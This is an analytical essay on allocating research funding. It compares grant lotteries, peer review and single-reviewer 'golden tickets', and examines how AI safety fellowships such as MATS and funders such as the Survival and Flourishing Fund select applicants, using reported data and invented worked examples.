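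(value of the project + private reward) × chance of funding − unrecovered cost of writing

Winning funding brings prestige or promotion, which benefits the winner but not science. The net loss is the research the applicant could have done instead of writing the proposal, minus any improvement the writing made to the project.

In the simplest case, reviewers make no mistakes. If a funder supports 15% of ideas, the standard for proposals rises until the researcher whose idea only just makes the top 15% gains nothing by competing. Researchers with worse ideas give up, while those with better ideas have to write proposals of the same standard. When there are fewer grants, the idea at the cutoff is more valuable, so its owner is willing to work harder on the proposal, and researchers with better ideas have to match that higher standard.

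Now suppose that 45% of proposals qualify for a draw and a third of those win. A place in the draw is worth a third as much as a grant, so applicants put a third as much effort into each proposal as they would in a competition that funded 45%. The draw also funds a third as many proposals as that competition, so the total effort per grant is the same.

The next table applies Gross and Bergstrom's illustrative values to perfect reviewers. The best possible idea is worth 1, and the last column adds a private reward of 0.25.

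| Scheme | Average value of a funded project | Research lost to writing, per grant | Net gain | Net gain with private reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition, 45% funded | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Competition, 15% funded | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.18 | −0.04 |
| Lottery, 45% qualify and 15% funded | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.09 |

The lottery funds weaker projects than a competition that awards the same number of grants, but it saves more research than it loses. When grants also bring prestige, the competition uses up slightly more research than it funds.

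Gross and Bergstrom did not estimate these values from data. The table probably exaggerates the waste, because polishing an already strong proposal helps less when reviewers make mistakes, so researchers do less of it. The model also assumes that a lottery attracts the same people as a competition, but applications to the British Academy roughly doubled after it introduced one.

Evidence on applicants' effort is thin. In 2014 Australia's main medical funder halved the length of its application, and researchers spent more time on it. This fits the model, in which effort depends on the value of the prize rather than the length of the form. Most applicants to New Zealand's lottery said it had not changed how long they spent applying. This also fits the model, in which a lottery that 22% of applications qualify for wastes as much effort per grant as a competition that funds 22%.

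The opinion piece *Why can't we make research grant allocation systems more consistent?* objects that applicants who expect a lottery would develop their ideas less thoroughly. One answer comes from the model, in which researchers write more if writing improves their projects, until the effort not offset by those improvements is as great as before. But this assumes that researchers know how much the writing helps. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024) says the benefits of proposal writing have not been measured well enough. It adds that managers or professional grant writers may do much of the work, in which case competition costs money but takes less research time.

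Lotteries could also save reviewers' time. Fang and Casadevall (2016), in *Research Funding*, proposed a threshold lottery for NIH, in which perhaps the top 20–30% of applications would qualify for the draw when there was money for 10%. Panels would no longer need to meet and argue about rankings. At the time, the centre that ran most NIH reviews cost $110 million a year, less than half a percent of NIH's budget. Even a large saving there would therefore matter less than a modest saving in applicants' time.

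Drawing lots before review saves much more. In *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025) give figures for the German university-teaching fund mentioned earlier. In 2024, 5,792 eligible applicants submitted texts of at most 1,500 characters. The fund drew 500 applicants by lot, of whom 461 wrote full proposals and 152 won funding. Applicants and their collaborators spent about 11 hours on the short text and 72 on a full proposal. The researchers put the total cost at €4.2 million, compared with €13.1 million for an ordinary competition, though that comparison relies on applicants' guesses about whether they would have entered one.

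Luebber and colleagues suggest using some of the savings to pay for more reviewers per proposal. That would probably not make up for having fewer proposals to choose from. Suppose quality follows a bell curve. If half of the 5,792 had written full proposals and the reviews had a reliability of 0.5, the 152 winners would have averaged 1.44 standard deviations above the mean. With the draw first, they would have averaged only 1.10, even if the reviews of the 461 proposals had been perfect.

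### Applications that look equally good

If reviewers cannot tell two applications apart, a draw gives both the same chance, while a panel that has to choose may decide on irrelevant grounds. A post on the philosophy blog Justice Everywhere tests this argument using the philosopher John Broome's principle that a fair distribution satisfies people's claims in proportion to the strength of those claims. Equal chances are then fair for equally strong applications, but unfair to an excellent application in the same draw as an adequate one. The principle supports a draw limited to applications of similar strength, or one in which chances rise with the score, better than it supports a threshold lottery.

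Applicants to the German teaching fund had similar doubts. About half preferred the lottery overall, mainly because it saved work, but only 35% thought it fairer than an ordinary competition.

Bedessem (2019), in *Should we fund research randomly?*, doubts that many applications are really equal. He argues that a project's interest depends on how many other lines of work could use its results or methods, and that a small panel sees only some of these. His example is George Beadle and Edward Tatum's work on how genes relate to enzymes. They grew mould on food that lacked certain nutrients, choosing vitamins that mattered to agriculture and the food industry, so the method was useful well beyond genetics. A food scientist might see an important difference between two proposals that look equal to geneticists.

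This is a good reason to ask a wider range of people before drawing lots. But it shows only that differences exist, not that a funder can find them at a reasonable cost. More varied reviewers may also disagree in more ways.

### Unusual ideas

Fang and Casadevall argue that scarce money makes reviewers cautious, because one negative review often keeps a proposal from being funded. They also think experts cannot predict major discoveries, so funders should spread their money widely and let some researchers succeed by luck.

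The philosopher Shahar Avin discusses computer models that support this view. In one type, simulated researchers explore a landscape where each point is a possible project and its height is the project's importance. Random funding can lead to more important discoveries than peer review if nobody knows the landscape well, because reviewers then favour projects close to what they already know. Avin calls the models fairly abstract and says that a real policy would also have to deal with cost and fairness. Bedessem replies that few projects are so unlike existing work that nobody can judge them.

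A more practical objection is that a partial lottery helps an unusual idea only if it gets into the draw, and the reviewers who decide what gets in may dislike unusual ideas. Veugelers and colleagues (2022) found that risky proposals did worse in the European Research Council's competition for early-career grants, and suggested that the first stage, when panels skim many short summaries, was partly responsible.

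Some advocates therefore want a pure lottery, in which nobody judges the proposals. That would remove the effect of reviewers' caution, but it would also make no use of their knowledge, including which projects cannot work. A threshold lottery with a low bar is a compromise, since an unusual idea only has to look feasible to enter the draw and doesn't have to outscore conventional proposals.

### Bias

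The initial screening also limits how much a lottery can reduce bias. Suppose two groups of equal size submit equally good applications, reviewers mark one group down by 0.3 standard deviations, and one in five applicants wins.

| Method | Success rate, favoured group | Success rate, other group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ranking | 24% | 16% |
| Funding-line lottery (15 of 100 funded outright, 5 of the next 10 drawn) | 24% | 16% |
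| Threshold lottery (20 of the best 60) | 22% | 18% |

Drawing lots among only a narrow group of proposals makes almost no difference to bias, because most of the biased decisions happen outside that group. *Funding lotteries for research grant allocation* (2024) supports this with simulations in which lotteries that only break ties are about as fair as ordinary peer review and about as good at finding the best proposals.

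A narrow draw helps more if bias mainly affects close decisions, as the SNSF feared it does. If reviewers score fairly until they have to separate near-identical proposals, and then fall back on an applicant's reputation, a draw among those few proposals removes the bias. But if the original scores are biased, only a wider draw or better reviewing will help.

### Learning what grants achieve

A draw also creates a randomised trial of the grant's effects. Adrian Barnett made this case in his 2016 letter *Funding by lottery*. He was following New Zealand's applicants but expected to wait at least a decade for meaningful results.

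The results of such a trial apply only to applicants who enter the draw. With a funding-line lottery, they would show what a grant does for borderline applicants but not for the strongest ones. This would help a funder decide whether to make a few more or a few fewer grants. A threshold lottery covers a wider range of applicants but usually lowers the quality of the funded applications more, so the funder might use one for only a few rounds.

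### Accountability, prestige and feedback

Many funders worry about how a lottery would look. When Barnett and his colleagues raised the idea with Australian agencies, a staff member replied, "It would make it look like we don't know what we're doing." Egger, then president of the SNSF's research council, acknowledged the same risk in *Random selection for science funding*, although he favoured a draw among borderline applications. Roumbanis, who himself favours lotteries, explains in a post for LSE (2019) that most people would find the idea absurd because it seems to replace scientific judgement with chance.

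Fang and Casadevall think a public draw would have the advantage of showing how many worthwhile projects go without money, whereas a ranking lets politicians believe that all the best science gets funded. They cite a report in which NSF rated 68% of applications as worthwhile but funded only a third of those.

Scientists seem to accept lotteries if reviewers remain involved. According to Wang, a survey by Philipps (2022) found that scientists reject purely random funding but accept a draw among applications that have passed peer review. Some SNSF panel members feared for the funder's reputation, but their trust grew with experience, according to Marco Bieri, who works there and spoke to Trentacosti (2021) for *Using lotteries to allocate research funding*. The SNSF draws lots for very few applications, so its experience is weak evidence of how people would react to a lottery that decided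 many more.

A lottery may also make a grant less impressive on a CV. Gross and Bergstrom would welcome this, because private rewards such as prestige make applicants spend more effort without improving the science. But one Volkswagen Foundation grantee's university treated his grant like any other, so the prestige and the wasted effort may remain.

Under Fang and Casadevall's plan, only applicants whom reviewers rejected would receive comments. Those who lost the draw could enter the next one four months later without rewriting their proposals, but they would not learn how to improve them. Each researcher could enter only one proposal per draw, to discourage people from submitting several speculative ones. This limit would not stop people from entering who would otherwise not have applied.

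Luck also affects large and small organisations differently. A university that enters 60 applications in a draw, each with a one-in-three chance, will usually win between 16 and 24 grants, which makes budgeting fairly easy. A laboratory with one application has a two-in-three chance of getting nothing. *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection* notes that gaps in funding may be especially harmful to large research groups, which have more salaries to pay.

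### More reviewers or smaller grants

Unlike a draw, extra reviews add information about the applications. In the example of 20 borderline applications, suppose that the average of three reviews has a correlation of 0.3 with quality. Six more reviews of each application, or 120 in total, would raise the correlation to about 0.48. The ten winners would then include, on average, 6.6 of the ten best applications instead of 6.0. That gain could justify the extra reviews for grants of a million dollars, but hardly for grants of £10,000, where a draw makes more sense.

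Bedessem would go much further and let all researchers, and perhaps members of the public, list the projects they want funded. The projects on the most lists would get funding. With thousands of voters, a proposal's success would depend much less on who happened to judge it. But most voters would know little about most proposals, and Bedessem concedes that rare subjects might disappear.

A funder could also make smaller grants to more people. Fang and Casadevall mention the epidemiologist John Ioannidis's suggestion to give every applicant a small amount. Cutting grants to a third of their size would let a funder support 45% of applicants instead of 15%, and nobody would have to choose between good and very good proposals. It is mildly encouraging that the projects funded with stimulus money, which were smaller and shorter than the institute's other grants, produced similar citations per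 dollar. The approach suits work that researchers can scale down, such as archive visits or pilot studies, but a clinical trial given a third of its budget may produce nothing useful.

### Letting one reviewer decide

Some funders let a single enthusiast overrule the panel. Since 2017 the Danish foundation Villum Fonden has let each reviewer in one of its programmes guarantee funding for one proposal. NSF proposes trials of a similar "golden ticket" in its 2027 budget request. The idea is that averaging scores leads panels to reject proposals that one expert loves and the others dislike, even though that expert may know something the others don't.

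Wang tested this with papers submitted to the ICLR conference, which publishes its reviewers' scores even for rejected papers. He could therefore study rejected submissions with one strong supporter, which was not possible in the earlier work on funded grants. He asked which of 10,625 rejected papers from 2017 to 2024, excluding 2020, the conference should have added if it had room for a few more. To find papers with a lone supporter, he measured the gap between the two highest scores and adjusted it for the average score and the number of reviewers. He then compared how often other papers cited the papers chosen under each selection rule within two years.

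The table shows the results when the number of extra places was 10% of the number of accepted papers. The figures are percentile points in the citation ranking for each year.

| Rule for choosing among rejected papers | Difference from a lottery | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average score | +6.6 | +4.1 to +8.7 |
| Highest single score | +5.6 | +3.6 to +8.5 |
| Most disagreement | +1.9 | −0.3 to +4.3 |
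| One unusually strong supporter | −1.1 | −3.6 to +1.0 |

Papers with the best average scores did 7.75 points better than papers with a lone supporter, which did about as well as papers chosen at random. Wang also compared 698 pairs of papers from the same year with the same average score and number of reviewers. In each pair, only one paper had a reviewer whose score reached the level normally needed for acceptance. The difference in citations was close to zero.

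Choosing papers by their highest single score worked almost as well as choosing by the average, because papers with one very high score tend to have good averages too. A lone supporter's enthusiasm is therefore not a bad sign, but it added nothing detectable to what the average already showed. The result is also not evidence against a funding-line lottery, because Wang's lottery drew from all the rejected papers, including the weakest, whereas a funder would draw only from applications near the line.

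Wang could find citation records for only 70% of the rejected papers, and the result could change if lone supporters were right about many of the missing ones. He also studied average citations, while supporters of golden tickets hope for a few exceptional successes. Most importantly, no reviewer in the study used a golden ticket. A reviewer with only one might save it for a proposal she knows more about than her score can show.

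There is a little evidence that discretion of this kind does no harm. At ARPA-E, the US agency for advanced energy research, programme directors choose projects themselves and tend to favour those that divide reviewers. Wang cites a study by Goldstein and Kearney (2024), which found no significant reduction in the projects' short-term performance. Villum Fonden could test this more directly by comparing the projects its reviewers rescued with those next in line by average score.

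## How AI safety fellows and grantees are chosen

AI safety research aims to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, for example by testing whether a model will deceive its users or help someone carry out a cyberattack. Philanthropic foundations, AI companies and governments fund it. Many people enter the field through a fellowship, spending a few months on a project with an experienced researcher.

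### Fellowships

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security), one of the largest programmes, places fellows in "streams", each led by one or more mentors with a shared research agenda. Applicants for the Winter 2027 round, which closed on September 6, first described their background, wrote short answers and took a 20-minute reasoning test. Those who advance in the empirical track take one or two central tests of research judgement and programming, and those who do well then apply to streams. Those who advance in the other tracks apply to streams straight away.

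At MATS, mentors review the applications to their own streams, often interview applicants or set work tests, and rank the people they want. MATS then matches these rankings with the applicants' preferences, so each successful applicant gets a single offer. Applicants can apply to any number of streams, according to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*.

Much more is known about the Summer 2026 round, because of an unsigned analysis of the programme's internal records, MATS (2026). It is on a separate website, and it isn't clear whether MATS has endorsed it. The table uses figures from one part of it, MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*

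| Stage | Applicants remaining | What decided it |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | A language model |
| Reached mentor review | 804 | Mainly a central score, graded by a language model |
| Tested, interviewed or ranked | 519 | Mentors |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | Mentors |
| Offered a place | 126 | Mentors' rankings |

About 6% of applicants got an offer, and a language model did most of the rejecting. Of the 2,077 people who received no offer, 1,399 (67%) were out before mentor review. For the empirical track, the central score was:

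score = 0.50 × research skills × relevance + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills

Relevance was 1 for experience that closely matched the applicant's chosen streams, 0.85 for experience in a neighbouring area and 0.60 for anything more distant. If each part is marked out of 4, an applicant with 4 for research and 3 for each of the other two would score 3.5 with closely matching experience and 2.7 with experience in a distant field.

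The acceptance rate at MATS fell from 33% in Summer 2022 to 4.3% in Summer 2025, according to a comment on the post *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has taken more than 200 people into its fellowship since early 2025. Mentors pitch projects to the fellows, who choose which to work on. Anthropic says it values applicants' ability to do research more than their credentials. It does not say how many people apply.

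LASR Labs, a 13-week programme in London, selects people through a skills assessment and an interview. It places them in teams of three or four after they spend a week looking at possible projects. The Pivotal Research Fellowship, also in London, has four selection stages, listed by Opportunities for Youth (2026): a written application, a recorded video interview, a work task set by the mentor, and a personal interview. Neither programme gives the number of applicants in its call for applications.

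### Whether the scores predict anything

No fellowship seems to have published how closely two of its evaluators agree about the same applicant. The closest evidence is a comparison of MATS's central score with its mentors' choices. In pairs of empirical-track applicants where mentors ranked one and not the other, the ranked applicant had the higher central score 82% of the time. Much of this agreement is circular, because most low-scoring applicants never reached the mentors. Among applicants who did reach them, the figure was 68%, compared with 50% for guessing.

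The central score was worse at predicting the order in which mentors ranked their favourites. MATS's *D2 — How consistent are streams with the central composite?* concludes that streams differ a lot in how closely they follow the central score. Among the 25 streams that ranked at least five people, the median correlation between the central score and the mentors' ranking was 0.20, and individual streams ranged from −0.60 to 0.88.

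However, all but one of these streams ranked 13 people or fewer. With lists that short, chance alone would give the correlations a standard deviation of about 0.41, and the observed value was 0.42. This spread is therefore not evidence that mentors look for different things, though they may well do so.

MATS has also compared applications with the ratings that mentors gave fellows during the programme. In three cohorts, a randomly chosen successful applicant had outscored a randomly chosen unsuccessful one 70–78% of the time on CodeSignal, a commercial coding test. But among the fellows, *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports correlations of only −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02 between test scores and mentors' ratings. It recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight.

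This is weaker evidence against the test than it looks. People who got in despite poor test scores usually had other strengths, so the test predicts performance less well among fellows than among all applicants. Suppose that, among all applicants, performance had a correlation of 0.2 with the test and 0.5 with the selection process as a whole. If MATS admitted the top 10%, and the test counted for about as much as the admission figures imply, the test's correlation with performance among fellows would be about 0.03. The three results average −0.09, with a margin of error of about 0.14, so they don't rule out this scenario.

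Other parts of the application were more informative. In MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, all the recorded features together accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in the three cohorts. These figures are too high because a model with many features and fewer than 70 fellows fits some of the noise. If the models used five features in the first cohort and nine in the others, as the description suggests, the usual correction reduces them to about 0%, 23% and 12%.

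The last two are equivalent to correlations of roughly 0.5 and 0.3, which is fairly good for people who had already passed a selective process. Those were also the two cohorts with scores from a central review of qualities such as research independence and publication record.

Mentors' ratings are an imperfect measure of success, though, because mentors had usually chosen the people they rated, and their marks for four separate qualities mostly reflected one overall impression.

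There is even less evidence about the language model's score, which now matters more than any of the older measures. The Summer 2026 programme had just begun when the analysis was written in May, so mentors had not yet rated anyone. MATS's *A8 — Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* provides an indirect check, using a five-hour take-home test that Anthropic and OpenAI set for applicants to their joint stream. Among the 87 people who completed it, the correlation between test results and the central score was 0.05 (95% interval −0.17 to 0.26). A low correlation is unsurprising because these people had already passed several selection stages.

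MATS's *Part C — Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* reports another check, in which a simplified version of the language model's sorting explained about 5% of the variation in earlier fellows' ratings. The central review used just before the language model explained about 17%. The analysis calls the comparison unfair because it tested only part of the new scoring. Nobody has yet shown whether the language model chooses well or badly.

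The programmes report what their fellows did next, but none reports what became of the people it rejected. MATS says 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in the field, LASR Labs says 90% of its alumni do, and Anthropic says it hired more than 35% of its past fellows. Some of these people would have found such jobs anyway. Anthropic's figure is especially hard to interpret because the company chose the fellows, supervised them and then decided whether to hire them.

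### Grants

Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025) is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, and its staff make most of the judgements about applications. In early 2025 it offered about $40 million for technical AI safety research. It first asked applicants for no more than 300 words, aimed to reply within two weeks, and invited the most promising applicants to write full proposals.

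The Long-Term Future Fund makes smaller grants, many of them to individuals. According to the fund's 2023 description of its method, one fund manager investigates each application. If that manager thinks it is worth considering, several managers score it from −5 to +5, and the fund makes the grant if the average is high enough. This gives the first manager a lot of influence, because colleagues may never look closely at an application he or she dismisses.

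Manifund, a funding website, gives each of its "regrantors" a budget to spend on projects they choose alone. It mainly checks that the grants are legal and fit its charitable purpose. An applicant has to convince only one regrantor, but each regrantor can support only a few projects.

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is closer to ordinary public research funding. The institute, part of the British government, launched the project in 2025 with about £15 million from governments, companies and charities. Applicants first send a short outline, and those who pass write a full proposal for expert review.

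### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses an unusual method called the S-process, short for "simulation process". Most of the money comes from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The method has six steps:

1. Organisations apply, and the fund recruits a small group of "recommenders" to judge them.
2. For each organisation, every recommender draws a curve showing how valuable the next dollar would be. The curve usually falls, because the first $100,000 tends to matter more than the fifth.
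3. The recommenders discuss the applications and may change their curves.
4. The funders decide how much weight to give each recommender, in effect giving each one a share of the money.
5. A computer simulates the recommenders taking turns to spend small amounts. At each turn, the money goes wherever that recommender's curve is highest, given what the organisation has already received.
6. The funders look at the result, make any changes they want and pay the grants.

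The simulation never averages the recommenders' opinions. In the invented example below, three recommenders have $100,000 each and rate the value of giving a dollar to each organisation from 0 to 10. Every dollar an organisation receives is equally useful up to $200,000, and any money beyond that is of no use to it.

| Organisation | Recommender 1 | Recommender 2 | Recommender 3 | Average | Grant by average | Grant by S-process |
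|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 1 | 1 | 3.7 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Y | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Z | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | $100,000 | $0 |

Recommender 1 spends everything on X, which the other two recommenders think is nearly worthless. They spend their money on Y. Z gets nothing, although all three think fairly well of it. The fund accepts this outcome and says its process generally favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that all of them like.

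Each dollar the recommender gives to X is one she can't give to Y or Z. This tradeoff makes the S-process different from funding whatever has the highest single score, and it may encourage recommenders to be careful. But in Wang's study, conference papers with a lone supporter did no better than papers chosen at random, so the benefit of backing such projects is still unproven.

The method also gives recommenders a reason to misreport their views. If Recommender 1 expects the others to fund Y, she can understate how much she values it and save her money for X. And if the other two think X is harmful rather than just useless, their low scores can't stop the grant, so they have to persuade her during the discussion or the funders afterwards.

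None of these funders seems to have published data on how closely its evaluators agree, how well their scores predict results, or what rejected applicants went on to do. The Survival and Flourishing Fund could easily calculate how closely its recommenders agree, because several of them record values for the same organisations.

### Differences from public science funders

AI safety funders often use fewer evaluators per application than NIH, which assigns at least three reviewers. A Manifund grant, for example, needs only one person's approval. The number varies more for fellowships, because someone who applies to many mentors may be judged by many people. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes interviews with twelve mentors in 2024 and acceptances from five, which was unusual. The other seven may have thought as highly of the applicant, because each mentor has only a few places.

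Decisions are also faster. Pivotal closed applications for its 2026 round on May 3 and promised decisions on May 22. MATS takes about two months from deadline to offers, whereas NIH applicants usually wait most of a year for funding. Speed matters because a project on a current AI model's weaknesses may be out of date by the time a slower funder pays for it.

AI safety evaluators are probably more likely to know one another and the applicants, but the evidence for this is indirect. Staff of the UK AI Security Institute supervise fellows at both MATS and LASR Labs, and Anthropic's researchers mentor at MATS as well as in their own programme. MATS's analysis found that a reference from someone at an AI safety organisation helped applicants more than any other kind of reference. Mentors later rated applicants with such references slightly higher, but the references added almost nothing to how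 well the central review scores already predicted those ratings. These references may therefore help well-connected applicants more than they help MATS predict who will do well.

The field has few large funders but many fellowships. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* lists 16 technical research programmes at its two more advanced levels alone. The fellowships are not fully independent. Constellation, which handles applications for Anthropic's fellowship, also runs a similar one, described in its *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*, and some MATS applicants were also being considered for Anthropic's programme.

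Applicants may also give every programme much the same material. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025), a rejected applicant, reports spending 22 hours applying to MATS. yeedrag advises others to polish their general answers for MATS, because most fellowships ask similar questions and the answers can be reused.

How much this matters depends on whether programmes make the same mistakes. Suppose the same people apply to five fellowships that each accept 5% of applicants. If the decisions were independent and everyone had the same chance, 23% of applicants would get at least one offer. If all five programmes made exactly the same judgements, only 5% would, and the other four would also reject anyone the first had wrongly rejected. The true figure must lie in between, but no programme has published the data needed to estimate it.

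## What the evidence suggests for choosing AI safety fellows and grantees

There are no published figures on how closely AI safety evaluators agree, so advice to these programmes has to draw partly on evidence from other fields. The finding most likely to apply to AI safety is that reviewers are better at telling strong applications from weak ones than at ranking the strong ones. That depends on how much applicants differ, and a fellowship that attracts both undergraduates and people with doctorates probably gets a wider range than an NIH panel does.

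MATS similarly concludes from its own analysis of mentors' ratings that it can hope to identify people who are unlikely to succeed, but that ranking applicants within the top fifth is "largely guesswork". Even screening out low scorers can exclude applicants whom mentors would rank. MATS's *B6 — How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* covers 575 empirical-track applicants who had reached mentor review. Mentors ranked 37% of those in the top fifth by central score, 24% of those in the next two fifths, and 14% of those in the bottom two fifths.

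The score was therefore informative, but a cutoff at the 40th percentile would have removed 33 of the 130 people whom mentors wanted. MATS goes too far in recommending a cutoff at about the 30th or 40th percentile on the grounds that people below it had almost no chance.

BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, has compared its ratings of applicants with how they did on a course. In *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, Jones (2024) reports that 14% of participants with the top rating produced a high-quality project, compared with 12% of the others. Top-rated participants did not attend more regularly. Discussion group facilitators singled them out more often (11% compared with 5%), but the facilitators may have been responding to the same enthusiasm that had impressed the application reviewers.

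BlueDot had accepted everyone in this comparison, so it covered a narrow range of applicants. Jones also looked up a few rejected applicants and concluded that BlueDot probably should have accepted them.

### Tests, interviews and past work

Employers have studied selection methods much more thoroughly than research funders have. Employers see only how the people they hired perform, so researchers used to adjust their estimates of how well a method predicts performance upwards, to allow for the narrower range of scores among those hired. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) argued that these adjustments were often too large, because many of the studies had tested existing employees who were not hired using the test, so the range was hardly restricted.

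The revised correlations with job performance are 0.10 to 0.20 lower than before for most of the best selection methods. Structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same questions and interviewers use the same scoring guide, now rank first. *Is cognitive ability the best predictor of job performance*, an article from SIOP, the professional society for workplace psychologists, presents this as a challenge to 50 years of research that favoured cognitive ability tests.

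A selective programme's results depend heavily on how well its selection measure correlates with performance. If a fellowship admits the top 5% of applicants on some measure, and scores follow a bell curve, its fellows will score on average 2.06 standard deviations above the pool's mean. Multiplying 2.06 by the correlation gives their expected advantage in performance, which is 1.03 standard deviations if the correlation is 0.5 and 0.72 if it is 0.35.

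Critics have replied that Sackett and colleagues in effect left most of the estimates uncorrected, and that the analysis did not account for job complexity, which may make ability tests look less useful than they are. Neither criticism is a reason to think structured interviews work badly. The dispute matters more for ability tests, such as the 20-minute reasoning test that MATS now gives at the first stage. Berry, Lievens and colleagues note that employers have long expected, based on the older, higher estimates, to lose a lot of accuracy if they gave such tests less weight.

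Hiring research does not compare interviews or tests with written research proposals, so the case for preferring interviews or tests is indirect. They let a programme give every applicant the same questions or tasks, whereas two proposals may have little in common. Interviews have this advantage only if they are structured. Mentors could agree on their questions beforehand and write down a score for each answer before they discuss the candidate.

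A work test can be fairly reliable. In Summer 2026 MATS offered a two-part test of "research taste", or judgement about research. About 394 of some 600 empirical-track finalists took it, according to MATS's *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*. Scores on the two parts correlated at about 0.64, so MATS's *Part D — Convergent & exploratory analyses* suggests dropping one part as redundant.

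That would save applicants time, but the second part makes the result more reliable. The Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.78 for the two parts together, compared with 0.64 for one. Both figures may be too high, because a bad day or undetected help from an AI tool could affect both parts. MATS has a "Cheated" label for applicants it believes misused such tools. MATS has not yet shown whether the test predicts how fellows perform.

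Past work is the most consistent predictor MATS has found. In MATS's *Part C — Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)*, reviewers' scores for applicants' publication records helped predict both mentors' ratings and whether fellows published after the programme. But people who have published before are likely to publish again with or without a fellowship. A programme that relied heavily on publications would also turn away many of the newcomers it might help most.

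### Measuring reliability

A programme could measure its own reliability with fairly little extra work by picking 100 applications at random from the whole pool and giving each to a second evaluator who cannot see the first score. The variance due to evaluators is half the average squared difference between the two scores, and the rest of the ICC calculation is the same as for the invented competitions earlier.

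Suppose the squared differences average 1.4 and the pair averages have a variance of 0.65. The evaluator variance is half of 1.4, or 0.70, and the applicant variance is 0.65 − (0.70 / 2), or 0.30. The ICC is therefore 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70), or 0.30. With 100 pairs, the margin of error is about ±0.18. That is precise enough to tell whether the scores are informative, but not exactly how many evaluators the programme needs.

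The sample should cover all applicants, because finalists differ less from one another and sampling only them would give a lower figure (range restriction). A separate sample of finalists would show how well evaluators make the hardest choices. If a language model does the scoring, running it again with the same instructions tests only whether its scores are consistent. The second score should come from a person, or at least a different model.

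Evaluators also need to record their scores before they talk to each other. If managers at the Long-Term Future Fund can see the first manager's score before they add their own, their agreement with it is weak evidence that the fund's judgements are reliable. The Survival and Flourishing Fund could save each recommender's curves before the discussion. Recording scores this way would not require extra reviewing at either fund.

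### An invented round with 1,000 applicants

Suppose 1,000 people apply for 50 places. Three reviewers score each application, and the average score has a reliability of 0.5. The programme could admit the top 50, or admit the top 25 and fill the other 25 places by lottery from the next 75. The table compares these two options with two wider lotteries, and assumes that ability and scoring errors both follow a bell curve.

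| Method | Average ability of fellows (standard deviations above the pool's mean) | How many of the ten ablest applicants get in |
|---|---|---|
| Top 50 | 1.46 | 6.2 |
| Top 25, plus 25 drawn from the next 75 | 1.38 | 5.7 |
| 50 drawn from the top 100 | 1.24 | 4.0 |
| 50 drawn from all applicants | 0 | 0.5 |

The top 50 scores average 2.06 standard deviations above the mean. The top 25 average 2.34 and the next 75 average 1.56, so a cohort with 25 people from each group averages 1.95. Multiplying these averages by 0.71, the square root of the reliability, converts them into expected ability. The lottery lowers the fellows' average ability by 0.08 standard deviations, about 5% of what strict ranking gains over choosing at random.

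Extra reviews would raise average ability by more than the draw would lower it. If the programme got three more reviews for each of the 75 people near the line and then chose the best 25 based on all six reviews, average ability would rise to about 1.6. That would take 225 extra reviews, compared with about 1,500 to get the same improvement by adding reviews for every applicant. A programme that only wants better fellows should get more reviews near the line before it considers a draw.

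The programme could share these figures with rejected finalists. A second panel would admit only about 12 (24%) of the 50 people the first panel admitted, and about 14% of those the first panel ranked 51st to 100th. Someone who narrowly missed could reasonably conclude that the result is weak evidence about whether they belong in the field.

Some programmes already treat applicants who came close differently from others they reject. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (updated September 2026) describes rejection letters from more than 20 organisations. Lateral Workshop tells its top rejected applicants that they were strong candidates, and ML4Good has seven versions of its letter for different reasons for rejection. Horizon's accelerator invites its best rejected applicants to a workshop in Washington and pays their expenses. Many other organisations send every rejected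 applicant the same letter, so someone who came close may be advised to take an introductory course, just as a complete beginner would be.

Nobody seems to have tested whether a more informative letter persuades people to apply again. A programme could test this by randomly choosing which finalists receive one. With 250 finalists split evenly between the two groups, it could reliably detect a difference of about 18 percentage points in how many reapplied. This would be far easier than randomising admission because it would not affect who gets a place.

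If the programme used the draw, it could follow the careers of the 25 people who won and the 50 who lost. It would have an 80% chance of detecting the fellowship's effect only if that effect were at least 0.69 standard deviations. For example, if half of the losers were working in AI safety two years later, about 82% of the winners would have to be working in it.

Few programmes are likely to have such a large effect. *Evaluation of the College Possible Program* describes a trial in which organisers in Minnesota randomly offered 134 of 238 students two years of preparation for university. The estimated increase in initial enrolment at four-year colleges was more than 15 percentage points. A fellowship with an effect of that size would need to hold the draw in about five rounds to have a good chance of detecting it.

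The difference between lottery winners and losers would be even smaller if some losers joined other fellowships. If 40% of them did and benefited just as much, one round could detect only effects of about 1.1 standard deviations or more. The comparison would still be useful, because it would measure how much this fellowship adds to what applicants would have found elsewhere.

### When a few people matter most

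Many people in AI safety expect a few researchers to produce most of the field's value. If they are right, a programme should use even weak evidence of who those researchers are. In the invented round, the programme misses about one of the ten strongest applicants every two rounds because of the draw. That would be a serious loss if the person would have founded an important research group.

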